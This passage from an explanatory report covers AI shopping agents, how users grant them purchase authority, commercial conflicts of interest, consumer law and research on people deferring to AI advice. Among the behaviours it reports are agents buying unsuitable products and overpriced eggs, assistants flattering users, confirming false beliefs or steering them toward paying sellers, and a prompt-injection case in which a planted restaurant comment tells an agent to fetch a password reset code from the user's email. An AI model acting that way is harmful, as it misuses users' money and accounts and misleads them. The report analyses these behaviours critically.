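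The five models that found out the most about the customer passed 70.2% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the five that found out the least. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model that missed a requirement failed even if it happened to choose the right television.

Each model tried each task three times, and all three attempts succeeded in only 34.2% of cases. That figure would have been about 19% if the attempts had been independent, each with a 57.2% chance of success, and 57.2% if the models had always repeated their first result. One successful purchase is therefore only moderate evidence that the next will succeed.

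The model bought something anyway in 54% of the failed attempts, or about 23% of all attempts. Some of those products may have suited the customer by luck. Visa also sells services meant to make such purchases safer, so it has some interest in showing that those purchases go wrong.

A shopping agent may be unable to check the shop with the best price. Amazon and some other retailers block outside agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). An assistant that reports "the cheapest I found is $119" should add that it couldn't check Amazon.

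Planted instructions, like those in the simulated restaurant market, can also put the user's accounts at risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, describes an agent that finds a malicious comment while looking for a restaurant. The comment contains instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email. The agent should ignore such instructions, because only the user can extend its authority.

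Asking users to confirm a purchase lets them catch mistakes the agent misses. For AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, a journalist gave a grocery list to Operator, an early OpenAI agent. Before paying, Operator reported that the ice cream was out of stock and asked whether it could replace a brand of plant-based hot dogs. A few months earlier, the same agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist. Most people would have stopped that order if they had seen "12 eggs, $31" on a confirmation screen.

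The total can change between approval and payment, for example when a shop adds a delivery fee. If the user approved $119 and the total is now $131, the assistant needs new approval, unless the user has said that small differences are fine.

Returning a purchase may be the hardest step to automate. *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?*, a plan by the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, rates purchases as medium to high in complexity and returns as high. A return depends on deadlines and eligibility, and the agent has to deal with both the shop and the courier. If an agent can buy things but can't return them, the user still has to do the more tedious part.

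Before it buys something, the assistant should tell the user who will handle a return. AARP reports that when Amazon tested a "Buy for Me" button that ordered from other shops, it warned customers that Amazon's return policies didn't apply.

### Four ways to give permission

The user can approve each purchase, set a spending limit, or leave a standing order for things they buy repeatedly. They can also have the assistant announce a purchase and go ahead unless they object by a deadline. The best option depends mostly on how serious a mistake would be, and the reasoning is similar to that for deciding whether to ask a clarifying question.

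Suppose the headphones cost about $120, and there is a 20% chance that the agent has picked a pair that doesn't suit the user, who would lose $80 by keeping it. A user who reads the order before approving it spots half of these mistakes. There is also a 1% chance of a gross error, such as a $600 studio pair, which would cost the user $500 and which they would always spot. If the user can't return anything, confirmation saves on average

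0.2 × 0.5 × $80 + 0.01 × $500 = $13.

A $150 spending limit prevents the gross error, so confirmation is worth only $8. If the user can return any pair for $15 in postage and trouble, neither kind of mistake costs more than $15, and confirmation is worth much less.

| What happens to a wrong pair | Value of confirming, no limit | Value of confirming, $150 limit |
|---|---|---|
| The user has to keep it | $13.00 | $8.00 |
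| A return costs the user $15 | $1.65 | $1.50 |
| A free return costs the user $5 in bother | $0.55 | $0.50 |

If reading the order carefully takes $1 worth of effort, confirmation is worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the third. The limit makes a large difference when the user can't return the purchase, but very little when they can. It doesn't prevent the more likely mistake of buying a $120 pair that doesn't suit them.

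These figures hold only if the user notices the mistake in time and can do without the money until the refund arrives. Someone whose rent is due would want a limit even if every return were free. The user also needs a monthly limit, because a limit on each purchase would still allow ten orders of $140.

A hot dinner can't be returned, but the loss from a bad order is small. Many users who say "order me dinner" would happily skip the confirmation if the agent had a $25 spending limit and knew about any allergies.

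A standing order suits groceries because the user doesn't have to decide again for each delivery. It needs a few conditions. An instruction such as "A dozen eggs every Thursday, up to $6, and ask me if they're out" would have prevented the $31 egg purchase. The assistant should also check every few months that the user still wants the order.

With a veto period, the purchase goes through unless the user objects, so a user who agrees doesn't have to do anything. But the assistant can't tell agreement from an unread message. A user who misses the notice may receive something they don't want, which wouldn't happen if the assistant had waited for approval. A veto period therefore works well for cat food, which the user needs to buy anyway, but poorly for headphones.

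### What current shopping agents ask for

OpenAI currently requires users to approve each purchase. On 13 November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet for US subscribers to its Pro plan. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company promises a security check every time an agent pays. The user adds a card once, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Before each purchase, they review the items, the total and the card, then approve the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network supplies a substitute card number for the payment, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

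A face scan shows that the right person approved the order, but they may not have read it. The approval also creates a record that the user authorised the purchase. This protects users if an agent buys something without permission, but it could count against someone who approved the wrong headphones by mistake.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time, within limits on the amount, the category or the period. Such limits could also help people keep resolutions. If the Friday user asked for a block on Friday takeaway orders, the payment would fail and the assistant wouldn't have to argue with them.

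Visa had described a looser arrangement in June, when it announced that it would connect its payment network to ChatGPT. Its chief product officer, Jack Forestell, gave the example of a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150 and lets the chatbot buy a pair. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that Forestell expected people to approve most purchases at first, and that after perhaps a thousand approvals, the agent might ask whether it could stop checking with them.

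A thousand approvals could mean that the assistant chooses well or that the user has stopped reading. If the user has never changed or rejected an order, the second explanation seems more likely, given how often models failed Visa's own test. The assistant could offer to stop asking for approval after a run of similar small purchases, but only for purchases of that kind, since fifty good grocery orders are weak evidence that it can choose headphones.

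Other companies already allow purchases without the user approving each one. PayBox, a wallet for users of Claude and ChatGPT, holds money the user has paid in, so losses can't exceed the balance. Users can also restrict it to purchases under $100 or require a notification before each one, according to Fortune (2026). A notification is useful only if it leaves them time to object.

According to *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* (Chen, 2026), Google's "Buy for Me" automatically buys a product once it meets the user's conditions on price and brand. The price may take weeks to fall far enough, and by then the user may have bought the product elsewhere. The instruction should have an expiry date, or the agent should ask again if a long time has passed.

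### Whose side is the assistant on?

So far the agent's mistakes have all been unintentional, but its developer, or the shop that runs it, may earn more from some choices than others.

OpenAI has begun showing ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. It promises to label every ad and to keep ads from influencing the chatbot's answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not accept money to influence an answer, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

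The promise covers what the model writes, but an advertisement beside the answer can still influence the user. OpenAI sets its advertisements apart with a grey background and the word "Sponsored". Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* doubts that this separates them much, noting that Google's advertisements once had a coloured background that gradually faded to white. A user who asks for headphones may mistake the sponsored pair for the recommendation. An agent that buys on the user's behalf should therefore name the pair it chose and say whether the seller paid for any placement.

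Outsiders could test the promise about answers by asking the same questions before and after a brand starts to advertise. They would need to ask each question many times, because answers vary a lot even without advertising.

Commissions create a more direct conflict. Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in 2025 and withdrew in March 2026, charged merchants 4% of each sale, according to Ortutay and Sweet. At that rate, OpenAI would earn $4.80 from a $120 pair of headphones, $10 from a $250 pair, and nothing if the assistant told the user that their old pair only needed new ear pads.

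OpenAI said at the launch that the fee didn't affect product results, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's 'Instant Checkout' Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. But eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reports that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT might rank one that offered Instant Checkout higher because this was more convenient for the user. The merchants who offered it also paid the fee, so a paying merchant could rank higher even if the ranking ignored the fee. Since the convenience was real, it is hard to say how much of the advantage was improper.

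ChatGPT Wallet avoids this conflict for now because OpenAI takes no cut of purchases in the early phase, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI联合美国运通、万事达和Visa推出ChatGPT钱包，初期仅限美国成年Pro用户* (2026). If OpenAI introduces a fee later, it should tell users when they approve an order, because that is when the information could change their decision.

Retailers have the clearest interest in a sale when they run the assistant themselves. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an estimate that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in a year, about 2% of Amazon's business. Walmart reported that people who used its Sparky assistant spent 35% more per order than the average customer. Sparky didn't necessarily cause the extra spending, since people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it. A customer on a budget might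 not welcome the higher spending that a retailer would count as a success.

A retailer also has little reason to let its assistant mention that another shop sells the same headphones for less. A delivery company earns nothing when its assistant suggests the lentils in the Friday user's cupboard. Such an assistant can still help a user find something in a large shop, as long as the user remembers who runs the assistant.

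Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab want to build agents that are "loyal by design", meaning they put the buyer's interests first. In their main example, an agent helps a buyer compare dishwashers and orders the one they choose. When the dishwasher starts to smell, the agent reports the problem to the manufacturer. It later arranges a return and a refund, and helps the buyer choose a different model. A shop's assistant could do all of this, but the shop has less to gain from helping with complaints and returns.

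The main commercial argument for advertising is that somebody has to pay for a loyal agent. OpenAI says that ads help fund free and cheap access for people who couldn't otherwise have it. Users who dislike the ads can pay for a higher plan or accept fewer daily messages on the free plan. The argument is reasonable, but it implies that people with less money get an assistant with a greater conflict of interest.

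Consumer Reports has an interest here, since the agent in its example relies on the organisation's product ratings. Loyalty also doesn't determine which of the buyer's preferences the agent should serve, so even a perfectly loyal agent would have to decide between burgers and curry on a Friday.

### Who is responsible for a wrong purchase?

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer protection law. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

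The guidance also covers disclosure. It gives the example of a deal comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and finds the cheapest match. The service should make clear how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and whether it has links with suppliers. An assistant that recommends headphones does much the same job, so under the same principles it should disclose any commission and say if it couldn't search Amazon.

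Suppose an agent buys headphones without a microphone for someone who asked for one. The shop is at fault if its listing falsely promised a microphone, but if the listing was accurate, the agent made the mistake. The CMA's principle then suggests that the agent's developer is responsible, since it also provides a service to the user. But none of the examples in the guidance covers a shopper's own agent ordering the wrong thing from an honest shop.

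The user often won't need to settle the question, because British consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. This right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, so if an agent orders the wrong dinner from a restaurant that made no mistake, the user depends on the goodwill of the restaurant or the developer.

Users can also dispute a purchase through their card company. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would ask, as in any other dispute, whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Visa is changing the data it collects to deal with cases where the customer and merchant both did their part but something went wrong in between. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protection for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods, but headphones that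 work and don't suit the user may not qualify.

Records of what the user asked for could help in such disputes. Visa's Mark Nelsen told AARP that the agent logs the shopper's instructions and that the system compares them with the purchase before it goes through. This check would catch a $200 pair of headphones if the user had set a $150 limit, but it would catch very little if the user had only asked for something "decent". That gives the assistant one more reason to ask what the user wants the headphones for.

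The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that an agent might not be a "faithful servant". An agent that steers people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break the law. The paper adds that personalised recommendations can make steering harder to see. A shopper can notice that a shop has put its own brand at eye level, but can't easily compare their assistant's pick with its picks for other people.

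EU regulators are also starting from existing law. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that UK and EU authorities have each explained how current rules, including those on consumer protection, competition and data protection, may apply to agents.

### How many people would let an assistant buy?

Many people want help with shopping, but far fewer trust an AI with the payment. In a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 adults that Visa released in September 2026, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, while 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. When the question named Visa as the company managing an agent's transactions, 61% said they would trust it, according to *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026). They may have been thinking of fraud protection and refunds, and their answer doesn't imply that they trust an agent to choose well.

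Other figures follow the same pattern. LAist's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) reports a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, including those who only wanted gift ideas. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* reports that completing a purchase was the least common use in a March 2026 survey of people in the US, UK and Canada who regularly use AI answer engines. Few shops supported such purchases at the time, which may partly explain the result.

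A general question about trust also covers very different arrangements. Someone who wouldn't let an AI "handle payments" might be willing to approve a headphone purchase with a fingerprint, or to leave a standing order for eggs at no more than $6 a dozen.

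## Does handing over small choices help people or make them dependent?

A standing order for eggs removes one small decision a week, and hardly anyone would worry about it. But suppose the Friday user likes the lentil curry and starts asking on Saturdays as well, then about films, then about which friend to see at the weekend. Some people fear that a habit like this feeds itself:

1. The assistant makes good suggestions, so the user comes to trust it.
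2. The more they trust it, the more often they ask, and about more things.
3. The more they ask, the less practice they get at choosing.
4. With less practice they choose worse, or feel less sure of themselves, so asking becomes even more attractive.

On this account, good advice keeps the habit going, because a user who likes the assistant's suggestions has no reason to stop asking. If it kept suggesting dishes they disliked, they would soon go back to choosing dinner themselves. Each request is also sensible in itself, so no single evening stands out as the one when they gave up choosing.

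*Dependence* is reliance that weakens a person's ability or confidence to choose unaided, or that they would not endorse on reflection. A user can trust an assistant and ask it constantly without losing any ability to choose, so the number of requests doesn't show whether they are dependent. Someone who asks what to have for dinner every night, but makes an omelette without fuss when their phone is dead, is only a heavy user, while someone who asks only on Fridays may be dependent if they can't settle on anything when the assistant is down.

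### People have always handed over small matters

People rely on calculators for sums, maps for directions and knowledgeable friends for choosing wine, and most are glad to have more time and attention for larger matters. Some skills fade as a result, but that doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) study how conversations with Claude can weaken people's control over their lives. They don't consider someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS any less empowered. A lost skill worries them only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge things by their own values or act on those values.

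Some rough figures show how cheap a rusty skill can be. Suppose that choosing dinner alone gives the user a meal worth 9 and costs 1 in effort, which leaves 8, and that the assistant's pick is worth 8.4 after the bother of asking. After a year of asking, the user is out of practice. Choosing alone now gives them a meal worth 8.5 and costs 2 in effort, which leaves 6.5. Compared with someone who never started asking, they gain 0.4 on every evening with the assistant and lose 1.5 on every evening without it. If they are without it on a fraction *f* of evenings, they still come out ahead as long as

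(1 − *f*) × 0.4 > *f* × 1.5,

which means that *f* has to be below about 0.21. They would have to manage alone on more than one evening in five before the habit cost them anything overall.

This calculation covers only dinner, but the habit may spread to larger decisions. Unlike a calculator, a general assistant will also answer a question about whether to leave a partner, in the same window and often in the same confident tone it uses to suggest a meal, so nothing in the tool itself limits what people hand over. Its mistakes can also be harder to spot. A driver who misreads a map ends up in the wrong town and learns from it, but a user who watches a fairly good film the assistant chose never finds out that they would have picked one they liked more.

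The habit could spread, but that doesn't mean it does. Parents and close friends also give advice on everything, and most people outgrow asking them what to eat. But if you rang a friend forty times a month to ask about dinner, they would eventually comment on how often you asked, which an assistant normally won't do.

### More use, more trust, more requests

People seem to think better of an assistant as they use it more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. On average, their ratings of the model's competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points a day, and their reported uptake of its advice rose by 0.08. These daily increases are small, at roughly 0.1 standard deviations.

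Some of the models had information about the user from earlier sessions or a long questionnaire. Their ratings for competence and usefulness rose no faster than those of a model that started afresh every day, and at first people were less inclined to take their advice. So repeated use seems to have built trust more than personalization did. The study didn't measure whether the advice was good, so it's unclear whether trust depends on good advice or just on repetition. If repetition is enough, people could also get into the habit of relying on a mediocre assistant.

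By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend. But every group used an AI, so the study can't show how much of this was caused by the five days of use. People who had used the personalised models felt about as capable in general as people who had used the plain one, but the study also can't show how capable they would have felt without any model.

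People also more readily ask an AI than a person to decide for them. Cheng and colleagues had 520 Americans discuss a work or relationship decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to another participant but were actually talking to a language model. In the first group, 20.0% of messages asked for a judgment, a decision or finished wording, compared with 11.1% in the second. Most of the gap came from requests for a decision (13.9% against 8.1%).

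Politeness may explain part of that gap, since it would be odd to ask a stranger on the internet to decide whether you should leave your job. The model may also have written differently when it played a person, which would have changed what people asked next. Within the AI group, people who had described AI more warmly before the conversation were more likely to ask for a judgment, with 55% higher odds for each standard deviation increase in warmth. This is consistent with trust leading to delegation, but the researchers could not assign people their feelings about AI, and those who felt warmly may already have been in the habit of asking.

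The clearest evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects these requests comes from a three-week study that Cheng and colleagues reanalysed. In the study, 1,015 people were randomly assigned to talk regularly with one of three assistants.

| Assistant | Messages asking for a judgment, decision or finished wording | Change over three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering (affirmed the user) | 5.4% | Rose |
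| Challenging (contradicted the user) | 5.5% | Rose, but not significantly |
| Balanced (did neither) | 4.4% | No significant change |

The difference is about one message in a hundred. The assistant that argued with people got just as many such requests as the one that agreed with them, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. Both assistants took a side. An assistant that picks lentil curry also takes a side, so a definite pick might encourage people to come back for more. But the growth in these groups came mainly from people asking the flattering assistant to interpret themselves and others, and asking the challenging one to judge what was right. An opinion about who was to blame for a quarrel is more likely to lead to a follow-up question than a choice of meal is.

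### Accepting an answer without thinking

Frequent asking is more of a concern if people don't check the answers, and Gideon Nave and Steven Shaw of the Wharton School found that they often don't. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, they describe *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt an AI's answer in place of their own thinking. They gave people logic and reasoning questions and the option of using ChatGPT, which was set up to give some wrong answers. People consulted it more than half the time, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer over 80% of the time. They were also more confident in answers they had taken from the AI.

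Those logic questions had right answers, so anyone who accepted a wrong one made a mistake, whether they noticed or not. Choosing dinner has no right answer, and someone who accepts lentil curry without thinking and enjoys it hasn't made a mistake. People can also usually feel when a suggestion goes against their taste, as the coin-flip studies showed, but they have no such feeling about faulty logic that sounds plausible.

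Choosing headphones is more like answering the logic questions. If the assistant wrongly says that a pair has a good microphone, a user who confidently believes it won't check. But accepting a wrong answer doesn't mean the user has lost the ability to find the right one. Shaw accepts that letting an AI do the thinking is often good, and is more concerned about education and health care.

### Following advice without lasting benefit

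*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the 2,302 participants, all in the UK, talked to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

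People followed advice about serious matters nearly as readily as advice about minor ones. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about users slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The researchers combined answers to questionnaires on mood, health and life satisfaction into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because problems are less pleasant to talk about. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

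The trial found that chatbot advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether either was better than no conversation. People who followed the advice felt better afterwards than people who ignored it, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People whose lives are already improving may be more likely to act on suggestions.

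The trial provides little evidence about dependence because one conversation can't create a habit. Experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to follow the advice. This could be because trust grows with use, or because people who like advice are more likely to start using chatbots.

The control group may be the most relevant for everyday choices. GPT-4o gave these people advice too, presumably on things like what to read or where to walk, and nearly six in ten took some of it. Two or three weeks later, they were no better or worse off than people who had asked about their careers. That is mildly reassuring about small suggestions, but people followed advice on larger matters even more often, which undermines the idea that they defer to an AI mainly when little is at stake.

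### Signs of harm in real conversations

Experimenters have to protect participants from bad advice, so Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Sharma and colleagues instead studied ordinary use, using Claude models to classify about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were from Anthropic, which also supplied the data.

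The researchers consider people *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They then looked for signs that it had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret.

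| Form | What happens in the conversation | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant encourages false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the assistant | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

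The rates of severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study, which adds that mild cases were much more common, occurring in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. The rates for signs of actual harm include cases with only moderate potential, which is why the last figure for actions is higher than the one before it. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

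A request to pick dinner ranks at or near the bottom of this scale. Help with low-stakes tasks counts as no action distortion, and asking for direction on minor decisions counts as mild. Only users who hand over many decisions in different parts of life reach the severe level. Sharma and colleagues also hold that deferring to someone is not a problem in itself. Adults sometimes choose to do it, and it disempowers them only if they end up with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that aren't really theirs.

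Small choices do appear in one of the study's more worrying groups. The researchers separately rated how far users relied on Claude to function from day to day. In the severe cases, the small questions were a symptom of a much larger problem. People consulted Claude compulsively over dozens or hundreds of messages, with questions including "should I shower or eat first". They also described crying because they couldn't make a decision, and dismissed therapy or family as no help.

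If someone in that state asks whether to shower or eat, the assistant should answer ("Eat first, the shower can wait") and then attend to how they are doing. Telling them to work it out for themselves would be unkind and useless. Sharma and colleagues similarly say that when someone is in an acute crisis, their immediate safety should come before any effort to make them more independent.

Users' ratings would not have revealed most of these problems. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, as expected, since regret was one of those signs. But it was above average when users had come to believe something false. Ratings are more trustworthy for a single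 dinner choice, because users soon know if they regret the meal, but they are weak evidence of whether it's good for someone to ask every night.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this was because the models changed, users became more open, or different people were leaving ratings. The classifications are fairly rough. The main model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels.

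For everyday choices, the most serious limitation is that the researchers examined each conversation separately. If someone opened a new chat every evening for a year to ask what to eat, each chat would look like a harmless question from a different person.

### What people notice about their own habits

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans online about AI dependence for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026). The participants were aged 18 to 25 and used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. The length of their sessions didn't distinguish the two groups. Some American states are introducing warnings for people who spend three hours with a companion chatbot, and a similar rule for general assistants would miss someone who asks forty quick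 questions a day.

The link with frequency is partly circular, however, because constant use was one of the main things participants meant by dependence. Those who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing AI dependence questionnaires, such as that they couldn't bear to lose access. Milton and colleagues conclude that these questionnaires, which borrow heavily from research on addiction, miss something. Some participants may also have said "dependent" when they meant that they used chatbots a lot.

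Some of the accounts describe a loss of ability or confidence. A programmer noticed their skills fading as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Another participant felt almost helpless without a chatbot when facing something new, despite knowing they could learn without one. A third felt they had to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. These accounts fit the dependence argument, but they are self-reports taken at one point in time, and people who already doubt themselves may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

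Most of the reported losses concerned coding, coursework, critical thinking or dealing with other people. One participant in the dependent group mentioned using a chatbot to work out where to eat. That may just be a convenience, whereas a student who never learns the maths has lost something they may need for years.

People are also poor judges of how much they hand over. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 52 people who had donated their chat histories ranked eight roles they used AI for, before seeing any analysis of those histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. Asking the AI to decide was their most frequent use, but it came fourth in their combined rankings.

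After seeing the results, 25 donors said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said they used it more than they wanted, and four said less. Asked for one change, 19 said they wanted to rely less on AI for judgments and decisions, while seven wanted to use it more. This is evidence that some donors were dependent on AI, in the sense that they relied on it in ways they didn't endorse on reflection. But they were judging all their personal use of AI, so their regrets may be about asking for marriage advice, for example, rather than about letting it choose dinner.

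Failing to notice a habit doesn't prove that it is harmful, since people also misjudge how much time they spend on social media. One donor explained that they tend to let AI make decisions when they are stressed, but want to work things out for themselves again when life returns to normal. If the habit reinforced itself, it should have continued after the stress passed. This person seems to have relied on the assistant temporarily, as people rely on a friend during a bad month.

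### What this means for dinner, films and headphones

The most direct test would be to have an assistant choose people's dinners for several months, then take it away and see how they managed. Researchers could record how long participants took to choose, how much they liked what they ate and whether they had begun asking the assistant about larger matters. None of these studies did this, so the case that handing over small choices makes people dependent rests on studies of relationships, careers and schoolwork.

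Letting an assistant choose dinner could harm users in two ways. They could become worse at choosing dinner, which matters little because the skill is easy to relearn and the worst result is usually a dull meal. They could also learn to hand over decisions that matter more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who find AI useful for factual questions may come to expect the same certainty about personal ones, and a run of good dinner suggestions might have a similar effect. In one of their public collections, people who used AI at least once a week were more likely to ask it for judgments and decisions than people who didn't use it regularly, but that doesn't show that the small requests led to the large ones.

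The number of requests is therefore a poor reason for an assistant to step in. Telling the Friday user that this is their fortieth dinner request would embarrass them over something that may be doing them good. The assistant has better reason to step in if the user says they can't choose anything any more, asks permission for routine things, or becomes distressed at the thought of losing access to it. If a user says they want to keep in practice, the assistant can offer to suggest two dishes and let them choose, or to leave Sunday dinners to them.

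Calculators and maps can only help with certain tasks, and an assistant can also limit which choices it makes for people. If a user types "just pick dinner for me" on a Friday, it can answer in two words. If the same user later types "just tell me whether to leave my job", it can ask what has changed at work and help them compare the options. Its short answers about dinner are no reason to answer the job question just as briefly.

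## What do developers' published rules say about deciding for users?

A developer can't write a separate rule for every everyday choice, so its *behaviour specification*, the written account of how its models should act, has to cover such requests in general terms. OpenAI published the current version of its specification, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Anthropic released its own, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. Both deal mainly with larger matters, but they cover when to follow a request, when to question it and how to use what the model knows about the user.

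These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, and only tests can show whether the models do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* includes a similar warning about Claude.

### Firm rules and defaults

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. The last column of this table adds an invented dinner example for each level.

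| Level | Who sets the instruction | Who can override it | Dinner example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nobody | Refuse to help poison a guest |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI | Don't suggest wine to teenagers |
| Developer | The company that built the app | OpenAI | Recommend only restaurants on this app |
| User | The user | OpenAI, the developer, or the user later on | No fish |
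| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Anyone, even by implication | Give a short reason with a pick |

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

A default applies until someone overrides it. OpenAI sets some defaults at the user level, which users have to override explicitly, and others at the guideline level, which users can override without mentioning them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. It sets defaults because a model that worked out every answer from general principles would be less predictable.

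Almost everything about how a model helps someone choose dinner is a default that the user can change. If a model normally offers three dishes, the user can say "just pick" to get one, or "give me three" to get a list again.

The developer level matters when the user asks a delivery company's assistant instead of ChatGPT. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up other shops. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant declines and offers to describe the shop's own. A delivery company could presumably give a similar instruction, and its assistant would then not mention the lentils in the user's cupboard. OpenAI expects companies that restrict their users too much to lose them to less restrictive competitors. But it also notes that users may not know about a developer's instructions. Users can't easily leave because of a missing suggestion if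 they don't know it is missing.

OpenAI also forbids its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models. If someone short of money asks about a paid plan, the model should tell them the free plan may be enough. The ban doesn't mention restaurants, so it wouldn't clearly stop a delivery company from telling its assistant to suggest a dessert with every order.

### Helping people choose for themselves

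OpenAI's new Model Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America reports that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI has also added a default on supporting human agency.

OpenAI's rules seem to support choosing dinner for the Friday user, even though that value alone could favour handing the choice back, since choosing gives people practice. OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and this user's intent is clear. The user has also explicitly asked the assistant to choose, which should be enough to override a default. And if Dworkin and Sunstein are right that people can exercise their autonomy by delegating, an assistant that names a dish supports the user's agency anyway. The value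 might still encourage the assistant to add a short lesson the user didn't ask for, such as "Next time, try asking yourself what your body needs."

OpenAI's new passage on reflection, which Mowshowitz quotes, is more useful. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and against one that replaces the person's judgment with its own by privately deciding what they "really" want. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, it can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if they had changed their mind just because it expects them to.

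Suppose the Friday user types "order me a burger", and the assistant is 80% sure that by Sunday they will wish they had cooked. Under this passage, the assistant can mention that they wanted less takeaway, but it can't order a curry instead, quietly switch to a smaller burger or delay the order until they have thought about it. This holds even if it is 99% sure, because the user still hasn't made the decision it predicts.

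"Just pick dinner for me" is different because the user hasn't chosen a dish, so the assistant has to predict what they would like. The passage protects only choices the user has already made, which leaves the assistant free to pick either curry or burgers.

The guidance also leaves open how often the model should raise a possible regret. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. Applied to every request, this would cover many small choices, such as eating a biscuit or watching a third episode of a series. A brief delay is worthwhile before sending an angry email, which can end a friendship and can't be unsent. A burger does much less harm, and the user probably already knows the case against takeaway food. OpenAI says that the model can raise such considerations "when appropriate", which leaves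 the model to judge how much the regret would matter.

### What the model may do with what it knows

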